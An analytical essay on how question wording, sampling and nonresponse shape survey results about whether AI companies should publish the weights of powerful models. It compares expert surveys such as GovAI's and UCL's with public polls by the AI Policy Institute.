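The word "unless" turns a ban into a rule about the burden of proof: if nobody knows whether a model is safe to release, the lab should keep the weights private. The lab must be able to "demonstrate" safety, but the statement doesn't specify to whom, so one respondent may have imagined a lab persuading its own managers while another imagined it persuading a regulator. "Can demonstrate" is also weaker than "has demonstrated", since a lab might believe it could make the case without having done so.

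"Sufficiently safe" probably hides the most disagreement. It could mean that serious harm is almost impossible, that the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, or that the release adds little to what people can already do with other models. Schuett and colleagues used similarly vague wording elsewhere, for example in the statement that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". People can agree on a principle worded this way without agreeing on a threshold. The wording also makes the principle hard to reject, because anyone who disagrees seems to be saying that labs may publish powerful models without showing that doing so is safe enough.

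Suppose two experts are considering a new model, and the developer's tests suggest it would give attackers little help beyond what they can get from models already online. The first expert maintains open-source software and thinks these tests are enough. She agrees with the statement because she thinks nobody should publish an unsafe model, and she believes nearly every model so far would pass. The second expert thinks no test before release could be enough, because anyone can retrain the model afterwards. He agrees because he expects the exception almost never to apply. Both choose "strongly agree", though only the first would publish this model.

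### Four ways to ask the question

A survey could put the issue in at least four ways:

1. **A flat ban:** AI companies should not publish the weights of their most powerful models.
2. **A ban with an exception:** AI companies should not publish these weights unless they have shown that it is safe enough.
3. **A presumption of openness:** AI companies should publish these weights unless there is good evidence that it would be dangerous.
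4. **A choice between two policies:** Should companies (a) publish these weights unless there is good evidence of danger, or (b) keep them private until an independent test finds that the risk is low?

The table shows how people with four different views would probably answer.

| Respondent's view | Flat ban | Ban with an exception | Presumption of openness | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | Agree | Probably agree | Disagree | (b) |
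| Publish after an independent test | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | (b) |
| Publish unless there is evidence of danger | Disagree | Could go either way | Agree | (a) |
| Always publish | Disagree | Disagree | Probably agree | (a) |

Agreement with a flat ban identifies people who would never publish, but disagreement groups together everyone else, from cautious testers to people who want no limits. People with three of the four views can agree with a ban that has an exception, the form GovAI used. A similarly broad range of people, leaning toward release, can agree with a presumption of openness. The UCL statement on open-source models resembles that presumption but has no exception.

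Someone could consistently agree with both the second and third versions. She may expect testing to produce clear evidence either way before any release, so the two rules would lead to the same decision. They conflict only when the evidence is thin, which is common with a new model. The choice question better shows what people want in that situation because they have to pick a default.

In this choice between two policies, people who would never publish model weights and people who would publish them after a test both choose (b). A survey would also need to ask about a flat ban to tell them apart. The result also depends on which two policies the pollster offers, as it did when the AI Policy Institute paired a ban on more powerful systems with different alternatives.

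### "Forbid" and "not allow"

People are often more willing to say "no" to allowing something than "yes" to forbidding it, though the two answers amount to the same thing in practice. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment published in 1941, in which Donald Rugg asked half of a sample of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said "no" to allowing the speeches but only 46% said "yes" to forbidding them. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because these exclude people with no opinion.

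Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples and found a larger difference, on average, than Rugg had. But the difference doesn't appear for every topic. In a 1989 survey, 32% of Americans said that the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said that it should forbid them. When the same survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", 35% would not allow it and 34% would forbid it. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, describes differences of ten points or more as the exception.

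Holleman's *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) describes experiments which suggest that people with similar attitudes express them differently depending on whether the question says "allow" or "forbid". Mild disapproval may be enough for "no, don't allow it", whereas "yes, forbid it" seems to require a stronger objection. This explanation doesn't depend on ignorance of the subject, so if it is right, experts could be affected too. Another explanation is that people without strong opinions endorse neither allowing nor forbidding, which would make the effect smaller among experts.

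The AI Policy Institute's question, "Should we open source powerful AI models?", is closer to "allow" than to "forbid", so a mild doubt is enough for someone to answer "no". Asking whether to forbid something can make more people appear to favor permitting it. In New Zealand in 1989, 13% agreed that the law should allow public speeches promoting racism, but 31% disagreed that it should forbid them.

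A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the institute's May poll, 56% said "no" to open-sourcing and 15% said "yes". If a question about forbidding it lowered opposition by Rugg's 16 points and raised support by New Zealand's 18, 40% would oppose open-sourcing and 33% would support it. Those are large effects by the standards of this research, so the true change would probably be smaller. Still, the poll is much better evidence that Americans are uneasy about open-sourcing than that most want a law against it.

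GovAI's "should not" is milder than "forbid" because it advises labs and doesn't mention a penalty. Some of the 43 experts who agreed with the statement might have hesitated if it had said "governments should forbid".

### The tendency to agree

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* notes that this can inflate support for statements in agree-or-disagree questions and finds that political scientists often overlook the problem.

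Researchers can measure acquiescence by giving half of the respondents a statement and the other half its opposite. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, examined a 2020 survey that did this with claims about American politics. Some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others saw that he did not. If wording made no difference, the share who accepted the first version would match the share who rejected the second. The gap was about 15 points on average. Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 and found a gap of about 12 points on the same online platform but only 5 on a better panel.

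All 50 statements in GovAI's survey recommend some safety or governance practice, so any tendency to agree with statements would have raised support for every one of them. If the effect were 5 points, about 79% of the experts would have taken the same side on a reversed statement about open-sourcing, and if it were 15 points, about 69% would have. Both are clear majorities, so a tendency to agree can't explain the result alone.

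A tendency among respondents to agree with whatever statement they saw might explain more of the apparent contrast between the two surveys. Agreeing meant supporting caution in GovAI's survey and openness in UCL's, so this tendency would make the two groups' opinions look further apart than they were.

Experts' education may not protect them from acquiescence. Decades of earlier research found that highly educated people are less prone to it, but on the weaker platform Cruz and colleagues found the reverse, with the largest effect among people who said they had postgraduate degrees. On the better panel, where the researchers could check respondents' stated education against the company's records, they found no link between education and acquiescence. They concluded that inattentive and dishonest respondents had produced the reversed pattern on the weaker platform, and that attention checks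 did not fully remove it.

So education does not reliably protect people from the effect of wording. But these experiments tested claims about minor political events, and many respondents must have been guessing. An expert who has argued about open weights for years has less need to guess, and seven people did disagree with GovAI's statement.

The public polls are more exposed to this effect, because many use online panels and some ask people to agree or disagree. A 15-point shift would not overturn a result such as the 86% who wanted an "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but it could easily overturn a narrow majority. Cruz and colleagues recommend avoiding the agree-or-disagree format, or else randomly giving half of the respondents the opposite statement. They generally prefer questions that ask people to choose between the two statements.

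### Opinions on unfamiliar subjects

People will also give opinions on things they know nothing about. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that did not exist. A third took a side, according to Smith (1981) in *Nonattitudes*, a review of research on such answers. Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that when YouGov later asked the question in Britain, 18% took a side, split evenly between repealing the act and keeping it.

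Most of these people were probably not answering at random. Smith describes a similar study of two real but obscure bills, on which between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion. One was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. Many respondents seem to have supported it because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, so their answers expressed a genuine opinion about inflation but not about the act.

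Something similar may happen when a pollster asks about open-sourcing AI. A person who has never heard of model weights might reason that powerful AI is dangerous and releasing it openly gives it to everyone, so open-sourcing must be a bad idea. Someone else might support open-sourcing because they oppose anything that leaves a few companies in control. Both answers reflect attitudes that matter politically, but either person could change sides after learning what open release involves. Defining the term in the question helps only partly. In its May poll, the institute told respondents that the code of an open source model is public, but not that the important part is a file of numbers.

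Some people answer survey questions even when they don't know what a word in the question means. In a 1950s study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the issue.

Pollsters can reduce the number of such answers by explicitly offering "don't know" as an option, which typically raises the share who choose it by 20 to 25 points. But not everyone who answers "don't know" is uninformed. Smith cites a national survey on wind energy in which interviewers judged that 45% of those who gave that answer were torn between the options. Some of the roughly 30% who took no side on open-sourcing may likewise have understood both arguments and found it hard to choose.

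This problem mostly concerns the public. In GovAI's survey, 13 of the 51 experts answered "I don't know" to a statement about enterprise risk management, a business method that many of them had apparently not heard of. None gave that answer to the statement about open-sourcing. So these experts were willing to admit ignorance, and they at least believed they understood the open-sourcing statement.

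*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010), a British study, found that people who were more interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that did not exist. People who knew more about politics were less likely to, but that effect was weaker. Machine learning researchers may also give opinions on regulations they don't understand, since a researcher can follow the dispute over open models closely and know little about how a licensing law would work.

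### What an introduction can do

Suppose a pollster tells half of a sample that criminals could download a powerful model and remove its safeguards, and that the developer could never recall it. The pollster tells the other half that hospitals can run such a model without sending patient records to anyone, and that universities can use it to check a company's claims. Both groups then answer the same question about open release. The first group would probably be more opposed, even though both introductions are accurate.

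Introductions like these matter most when people have few other facts to draw on. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes experiments on the USA Patriot Act, a real law that most people knew little about. Simple changes to the question's wording, content and answer options greatly changed the responses, because people searched the question for clues about what to think.

Adding a favourable word to a question can change the answers. In 1974, half of a sample of Americans were asked whether someone who opposed religion should be "allowed to speak" in their community, and 65.8% said yes. When the other half were asked whether that person should be "allowed the freedom to speak", 71.7% said yes. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. They found the effect in five countries,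 including the United States, and only where people attached particular importance to freedom. "Open" may similarly raise support among programmers who value openness but mean little to most voters.

An earlier question can influence answers in the same way as an introduction. Silber and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which 37% of Americans said communist reporters should be allowed into the United States. Among people first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters, 73% said so. The effect has been less consistent in later studies, but the idea of fair exchange could easily affect answers in a survey on AI. If a pollster first asked whether Americans should be able to download Chinese models, more people might say American companies should publish theirs.

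Presenting an argument from each side, as the AI Policy Institute did in its May poll, is better than naming only risks or only benefits. But the question that follows may affect how people weigh the arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* tested this in three experiments with 655 people, who read arguments for and against on topics such as euthanasia and barbecues in public places. Those considering whether to forbid something moved further from their original opinion than those considering whether to allow it, and they judged the two sides' arguments more evenly. Arguments for and against open weights might therefore shift opinions more when people are asked whether to forbid their release than when they are asked whether to allow it.

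Experts have usually heard the main arguments already, so an introduction should change their answers less. It could still affect which considerations come to mind when people spend a few seconds on each statement.

### Agreement on the burden of proof

Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement throughout their survey, but call this "a feature, not a bug". They think the first step is to find the practices that have broad support, and that the details can be worked out later. A critic could say that GovAI's statement is too vague for agreement with it to mean anything.

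The statement on open-sourcing doesn't set a standard of proof, but it does specify who has to provide the proof. When the danger of a new model is unknown, a lab that follows the statement keeps the weights private, whereas a lab that follows a presumption of openness publishes them. By contrast, the NTIA's 2024 recommendation against legal restrictions put the burden of proof on those who wanted such restrictions. Not everyone accepted the statement, which also suggests that it has content.

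This reply seems right, but it depends on respondents having noticed where the statement placed the burden of proof. Some may have read it quickly and agreed only that unsafe releases are bad. A new survey could check this by giving half of its experts GovAI's statement and the other half the presumption of openness. If most of the first group agreed and most of the second disagreed, that would show a clear preference about the burden of proof. If large majorities of both groups agreed, the 84% would be weak evidence of anything beyond a wish to avoid unsafe releases.

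## Who was asked, who answered and how far groups can be compared

GovAI invited 92 experts to its 2023 survey, and 41 didn't answer. Depending on what those 41 thought, the share of invited experts who agreed with the statement on open-sourcing could be from 47% to 91%. Surveys of conference authors have much lower response rates, and most polls of the public rely on people who volunteered for online panels.

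No published survey seems to have asked both experts and the public the same question about open release, so differences between their percentages are weak evidence that one group is more cautious than the other.

### Three ways of choosing respondents

GovAI invited 92 people to take its survey. Schuett and colleagues argue that the small sample is less worrying than it looks, because AI safety and governance is a small field and the list includes many of its leading experts. That is a reasonable defence if the survey is meant to show what this field thought. But the list depended on whom the team knew and rated highly, and another organisation would have chosen different people. Strictly, the result can represent only the 92 people invited, and readers have to judge how similar a wider group would be.

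Researchers can also struggle to control who answers an invitation-only survey. *Expert Survey*, the 2025 study of research priorities, received 53 responses, fewer than its authors had hoped for despite extensive outreach. They warn that people may have forwarded the survey to experts who weren't on the list, which would make it impossible to calculate a true response rate.

A second method is to invite everyone who published at certain conferences, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019. The researchers still choose the conferences and years, but they don't judge each person's expertise, and another team can repeat the procedure. The results can represent people who publish at those conferences, but they are a poor guide to the views of engineers who build products without publishing, or of people who work on AI policy.

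Which technical conferences a survey recruits from may not matter much. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited authors from six venues, after earlier rounds had covered only two. Where they checked, people who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. They asked mainly for forecasts, though, so this may not hold for opinions on open release.

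Including other kinds of event could make more difference. For Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, researchers listed speakers and authors from 21 conferences, including trade events, a conference on fairness and a summit on AI and democracy. They found email addresses for 7,933 people, of whom 1,013 (about one in eight) responded. Nobody has census-style figures for AI experts, so Pew left the experts' answers unweighted and says they represent only the people who responded.

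Public polls on AI usually use the third method, an opt-in panel. YouGov's August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, drew its sample from such a panel and weighted it by age, gender, race, education, past votes, party and voter registration. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll weighted by fewer traits, but also by whether people had passed attention checks. These polls can represent American citizens or voters if panel members think like other people with the same traits, but neither poll weighted by attitudes to technology.

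Random recruitment only partly avoids this problem. Pew Research Center recruits its public panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses. In August 2024, 91% of the panel members it selected answered its survey on AI. The cumulative response rate, which also counts people who declined to join the panel or later left it, was 3%.

### What the 41 missing experts could change

In GovAI's survey, 43 of the 51 respondents agreed with the statement on open-sourcing. Agreement among all 92 people on the list would have been between 47% (43 of 92) if none of the 41 nonrespondents agreed and 91% (84 of 92) if all of them did.

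A conventional margin of error gives a much narrower range because it treats the 51 as a random draw from the 92, although each person on the list decided whether to answer. The standard error for 84.3% agreement among 51 people is √(0.843 × 0.157 ÷ 51), or 5.1 percentage points. More than half of the list answered, so a correction of √(41 ÷ 91) reduces this to 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.7 points either way, or 78% to 91%.

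It is unlikely that all or none of the 41 invited experts who didn't answer would have agreed with the statement. If four of them would have, a majority of the full list supported it. If half would have, support was about 69%. So it is fairly safe to say that most of the invited experts agreed, but the claim that more than four in five did holds only if the experts who didn't answer were similar to those who did.

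The error from nonresponse is a simple product:

error = share who did not answer × (agreement among those who answered − agreement among those who did not)

If agreement were 20 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the published figure from GovAI's survey would be about 9 points too high, because 45% of the list didn't answer. The same difference would make the UCL team's result about 19 points too high, because the team analysed answers from only 4.3% of the researchers it emailed. Correcting an error that large could turn a modest majority for open source into a minority.

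A large number of responses doesn't remove nonresponse bias. With 4,260 responses, the UCL survey would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points if nonresponse were random. But if just over half of respondents favoured open source, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 2% to 98%, depending on the views of those who didn't respond.

People who answer surveys about AI may differ in opinion from those who don't. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), a survey of experts on when human-level AI would arrive, Müller and Bostrom quote a refusal from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the subject misguided: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Open-source developers who received a list of 50 safety practices might have declined to respond for a similar reason, and the survey would then have missed the people most likely to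 disagree.

Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't responded to their survey to find out what they thought. Three answered, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the average for their group. This is the opposite of what the Dreyfus letter would suggest, but three people who answered after a personal request can't tell us much about those who still didn't.

Researchers can also try to make the invitation appeal to people regardless of their views. Grace and colleagues kept their description of the survey vague and tested a $50 reward on a pilot group. The reward raised the response rate substantially, so they offered it to everyone, and 15% of those they reached took part. After a poor start, Pew Research Center added a $25 gift card, but it also rewrote the invitation to emphasize the topic more. Emphasizing the topic may bring in more answers, but it may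 also attract people who already care about AI.

In the 2019 survey, the share of academics was 12 percentage points higher among respondents than among nonrespondents. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which draws on the same survey, describes this as a common bias in surveys of AI talent. The bias probably had little effect on the results about sharing. On a scale from 0 to 5, academics scored 0.49 points higher than people in industry on sharing trained models, so overrepresenting academics by 12 percentage points would raise the average by only about 0.06.

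A difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents with the same job would be harder to find. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports only small differences between the two groups in seniority, citations, gender and country. This comparison could rule out a large bias from those traits but not from unmeasured ones, such as strong views on AI.

### Why small groups rarely reveal a difference

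Suppose 85% of all lab staff and 65% of all academics agree with a statement on open release. In a survey of 25 lab staff and 11 academics, the numbers in GovAI's comparison, about 21 of the lab staff and seven of the academics would agree on average.

The standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 25 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 11), or 16 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 31 points. The real gap of 20 points is well inside that margin. A standard test would detect the gap in only about one in four repeats of the survey.

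GovAI's survey was less likely to detect the gap because it adjusted for comparing the groups on 50 statements. If the groups differed only on this statement, the adjustment cuts the chance of detecting the gap to about one in thirty. A survey that compared the groups on a single statement, with no adjustment, would still need roughly 70 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Finding no significant difference between academics and lab staff on open-sourcing is very weak evidence that the two groups agreed. Academics' mean score was 0.12 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.74. Academics in general could be almost a full point more supportive than lab staff, or 0.6 points less supportive. A full point is the distance between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree".

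In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues did not report the gap between academic and industry researchers on sharing trained models as significant. The gap was 0.49 points, with a margin of error of about 0.46, so it would just pass the usual significance test if it were the only comparison. But it was one of seven, so it could be due to chance. A larger survey might well find that industry researchers are less keen on sharing models than academics.

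### Employers and their interests

Companies that sell hosted access may gain from limits on open release, because downloadable models compete with their product. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports an observation that AI companies became more secretive as their models became economically useful, and that secrecy could let them keep more of the value. Limits on open release could hurt businesses that host or build on open models. Company positions roughly follow these interests. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI favour closed frontier models, while NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face favour open weights.

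Academics also have an interest, since Tse and colleagues single out academic institutions and AI safety organisations as groups whose research benefits from open weights. The academics and civil society staff in GovAI's survey worked for the kinds of organisation that could lose from restrictions, yet they supported the statement about as strongly as lab staff. This is slight evidence against the idea that people answered according to their employers' interests. But the named academics include a philosopher and a law professor, whose work may not require downloading models.

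GovAI's statement on deploying powerful models only through an API provides another check on whether lab staff answered in their employers' commercial interest. This policy is close to the business model of a company that sells hosted access, so self-interested staff should have supported it especially strongly. The mean for lab staff was 1.08, compared with 1.47 for academics and civil society combined. Lab staff also gave less support to notifying governments before deploying a powerful model (0.55 against 1.23), which would restrict their own companies. The groups are too small for either gap to be conclusive, but the first is the opposite of what simple self-interest would predict.

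The 2019 survey fits that explanation better. People in industry scored lower than academics on sharing trained models, training data, algorithms and code, all of which a company might want to keep from competitors. The two groups scored almost the same on sharing results and descriptions of methods, which have less commercial value. Only the gap on trained models is larger than its margin of error, so this is weak evidence at most.

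Dismissing lab staff's views because of who pays them would mean ignoring the people who arguably know the risks best. They can test models before anyone outside the company sees them, and they learn how customers try to misuse the models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had experience that few academics have when he predicted that open-sourcing AI would come to look unwise.

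Staff at a company that sells hosted access might want proof of safety before weights are released because they know the risks, because it serves their employer's commercial interest, or both. Staff at companies that publish weights would provide a better test, because they also know powerful models well but their employers benefit from openness. If they too wanted proof of safety before release, self-interest would be a poor explanation for that view. If they didn't, the two well-informed groups would disagree in line with their employers' interests.

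The expert surveys contain very few such people, as far as anyone can tell:

- **GovAI, 2023:** The named lab staff all listed Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and one other person listed Hugging Face. Only one person ticked "other tech company", the option that would have covered most smaller developers of open models.
- **The 2024 survey on systemic risks:** Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry.
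- **The 2019 researcher survey:** About a third of respondents worked in industry, but the paper doesn't list their employers. Only 12% worked anywhere in Asia, and very few in China, whose companies now publish the strongest open-weight models.

Someone who knows a model's risks may still not know what outsiders would lose without access to its weights. People at universities and small firms are better placed to judge that loss than lab staff, who can study their own company's weights when their job allows.

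The public seems to trust AI companies' motives more than it trusts them to set the rules. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 68% of voters thought companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest. In June 2026, the institute gave respondents the argument that AI companies understand the technology best and should lead on safety standards. Only 24% preferred that approach, while 62% wanted the government to lead.

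### Which comparisons are valid

The table lists the main surveys on release or review. The last column gives the comparisons that their results can support.

| Survey | Date | People it tried to reach | Answers | Type of question | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Sept–Oct 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 524 of 3,030 | How strong the duty to share is | Between parts of research |
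| NLP researchers | May–June 2022 | Authors with at least two recent papers in the field | 327, about 5% of those eligible | Whether releasing an easily misused system is unethical | With other statements in the survey |
| Schuett and colleagues | Apr–May 2023 | 92 chosen experts | 51 of 92 | Ban with an exception | With other statements in the survey |
| AI Policy Institute | Sept 2023 | US voters | 1,118 | For or against open-sourcing | Rough, with the May poll |
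| AI Policy Institute | May, probably 2024 | US public | 1,053 | Yes or no to open-sourcing | Rough, with the 2023 poll and UCL |
| UCL | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 of 99,516 | Statement in favour of open source | Rough, with the May poll |
| Systemic risk experts | Aug 2024 | 303 chosen experts | 76 of 303 | Whether staged release would reduce risk | With other measures in the survey |
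| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Likely US voters | 1,007 | For or against review before release | With other review questions in the poll |

In GovAI's survey, 84% of experts opposed open-sourcing models unless they were shown to be safe. The May poll, in which 56% of Americans opposed open-sourcing, made no such exception. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that experts are more cautious, as some of those Americans may have wanted a stricter rule than the experts did.

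The May poll and the UCL survey are easier to compare, because they probably took place within three months of each other and neither question included an exception. Most of the researchers favoured open source, while only 15% of the Americans did. That gap of at least 35 points is larger than the wording effects found in most experiments, so researchers probably were more favourable to openness than the American public. It is impossible to say by how much, because few researchers replied, they weren't all American, and the Americans polled had just read an argument about biological weapons.

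A more reliable comparison would put the same question to both groups. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they compared researchers' trust in institutions with answers to similar questions in a 2018 survey of Americans. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the public gave it 1.06. The public trusted the US military more, giving it 1.56, while researchers working in the United States gave it 0.73. Pew Research Center surveyed experts and the public within a few months of each other in 2024. A similar pair of surveys could include a question on open weights, with a definition that both groups read first.
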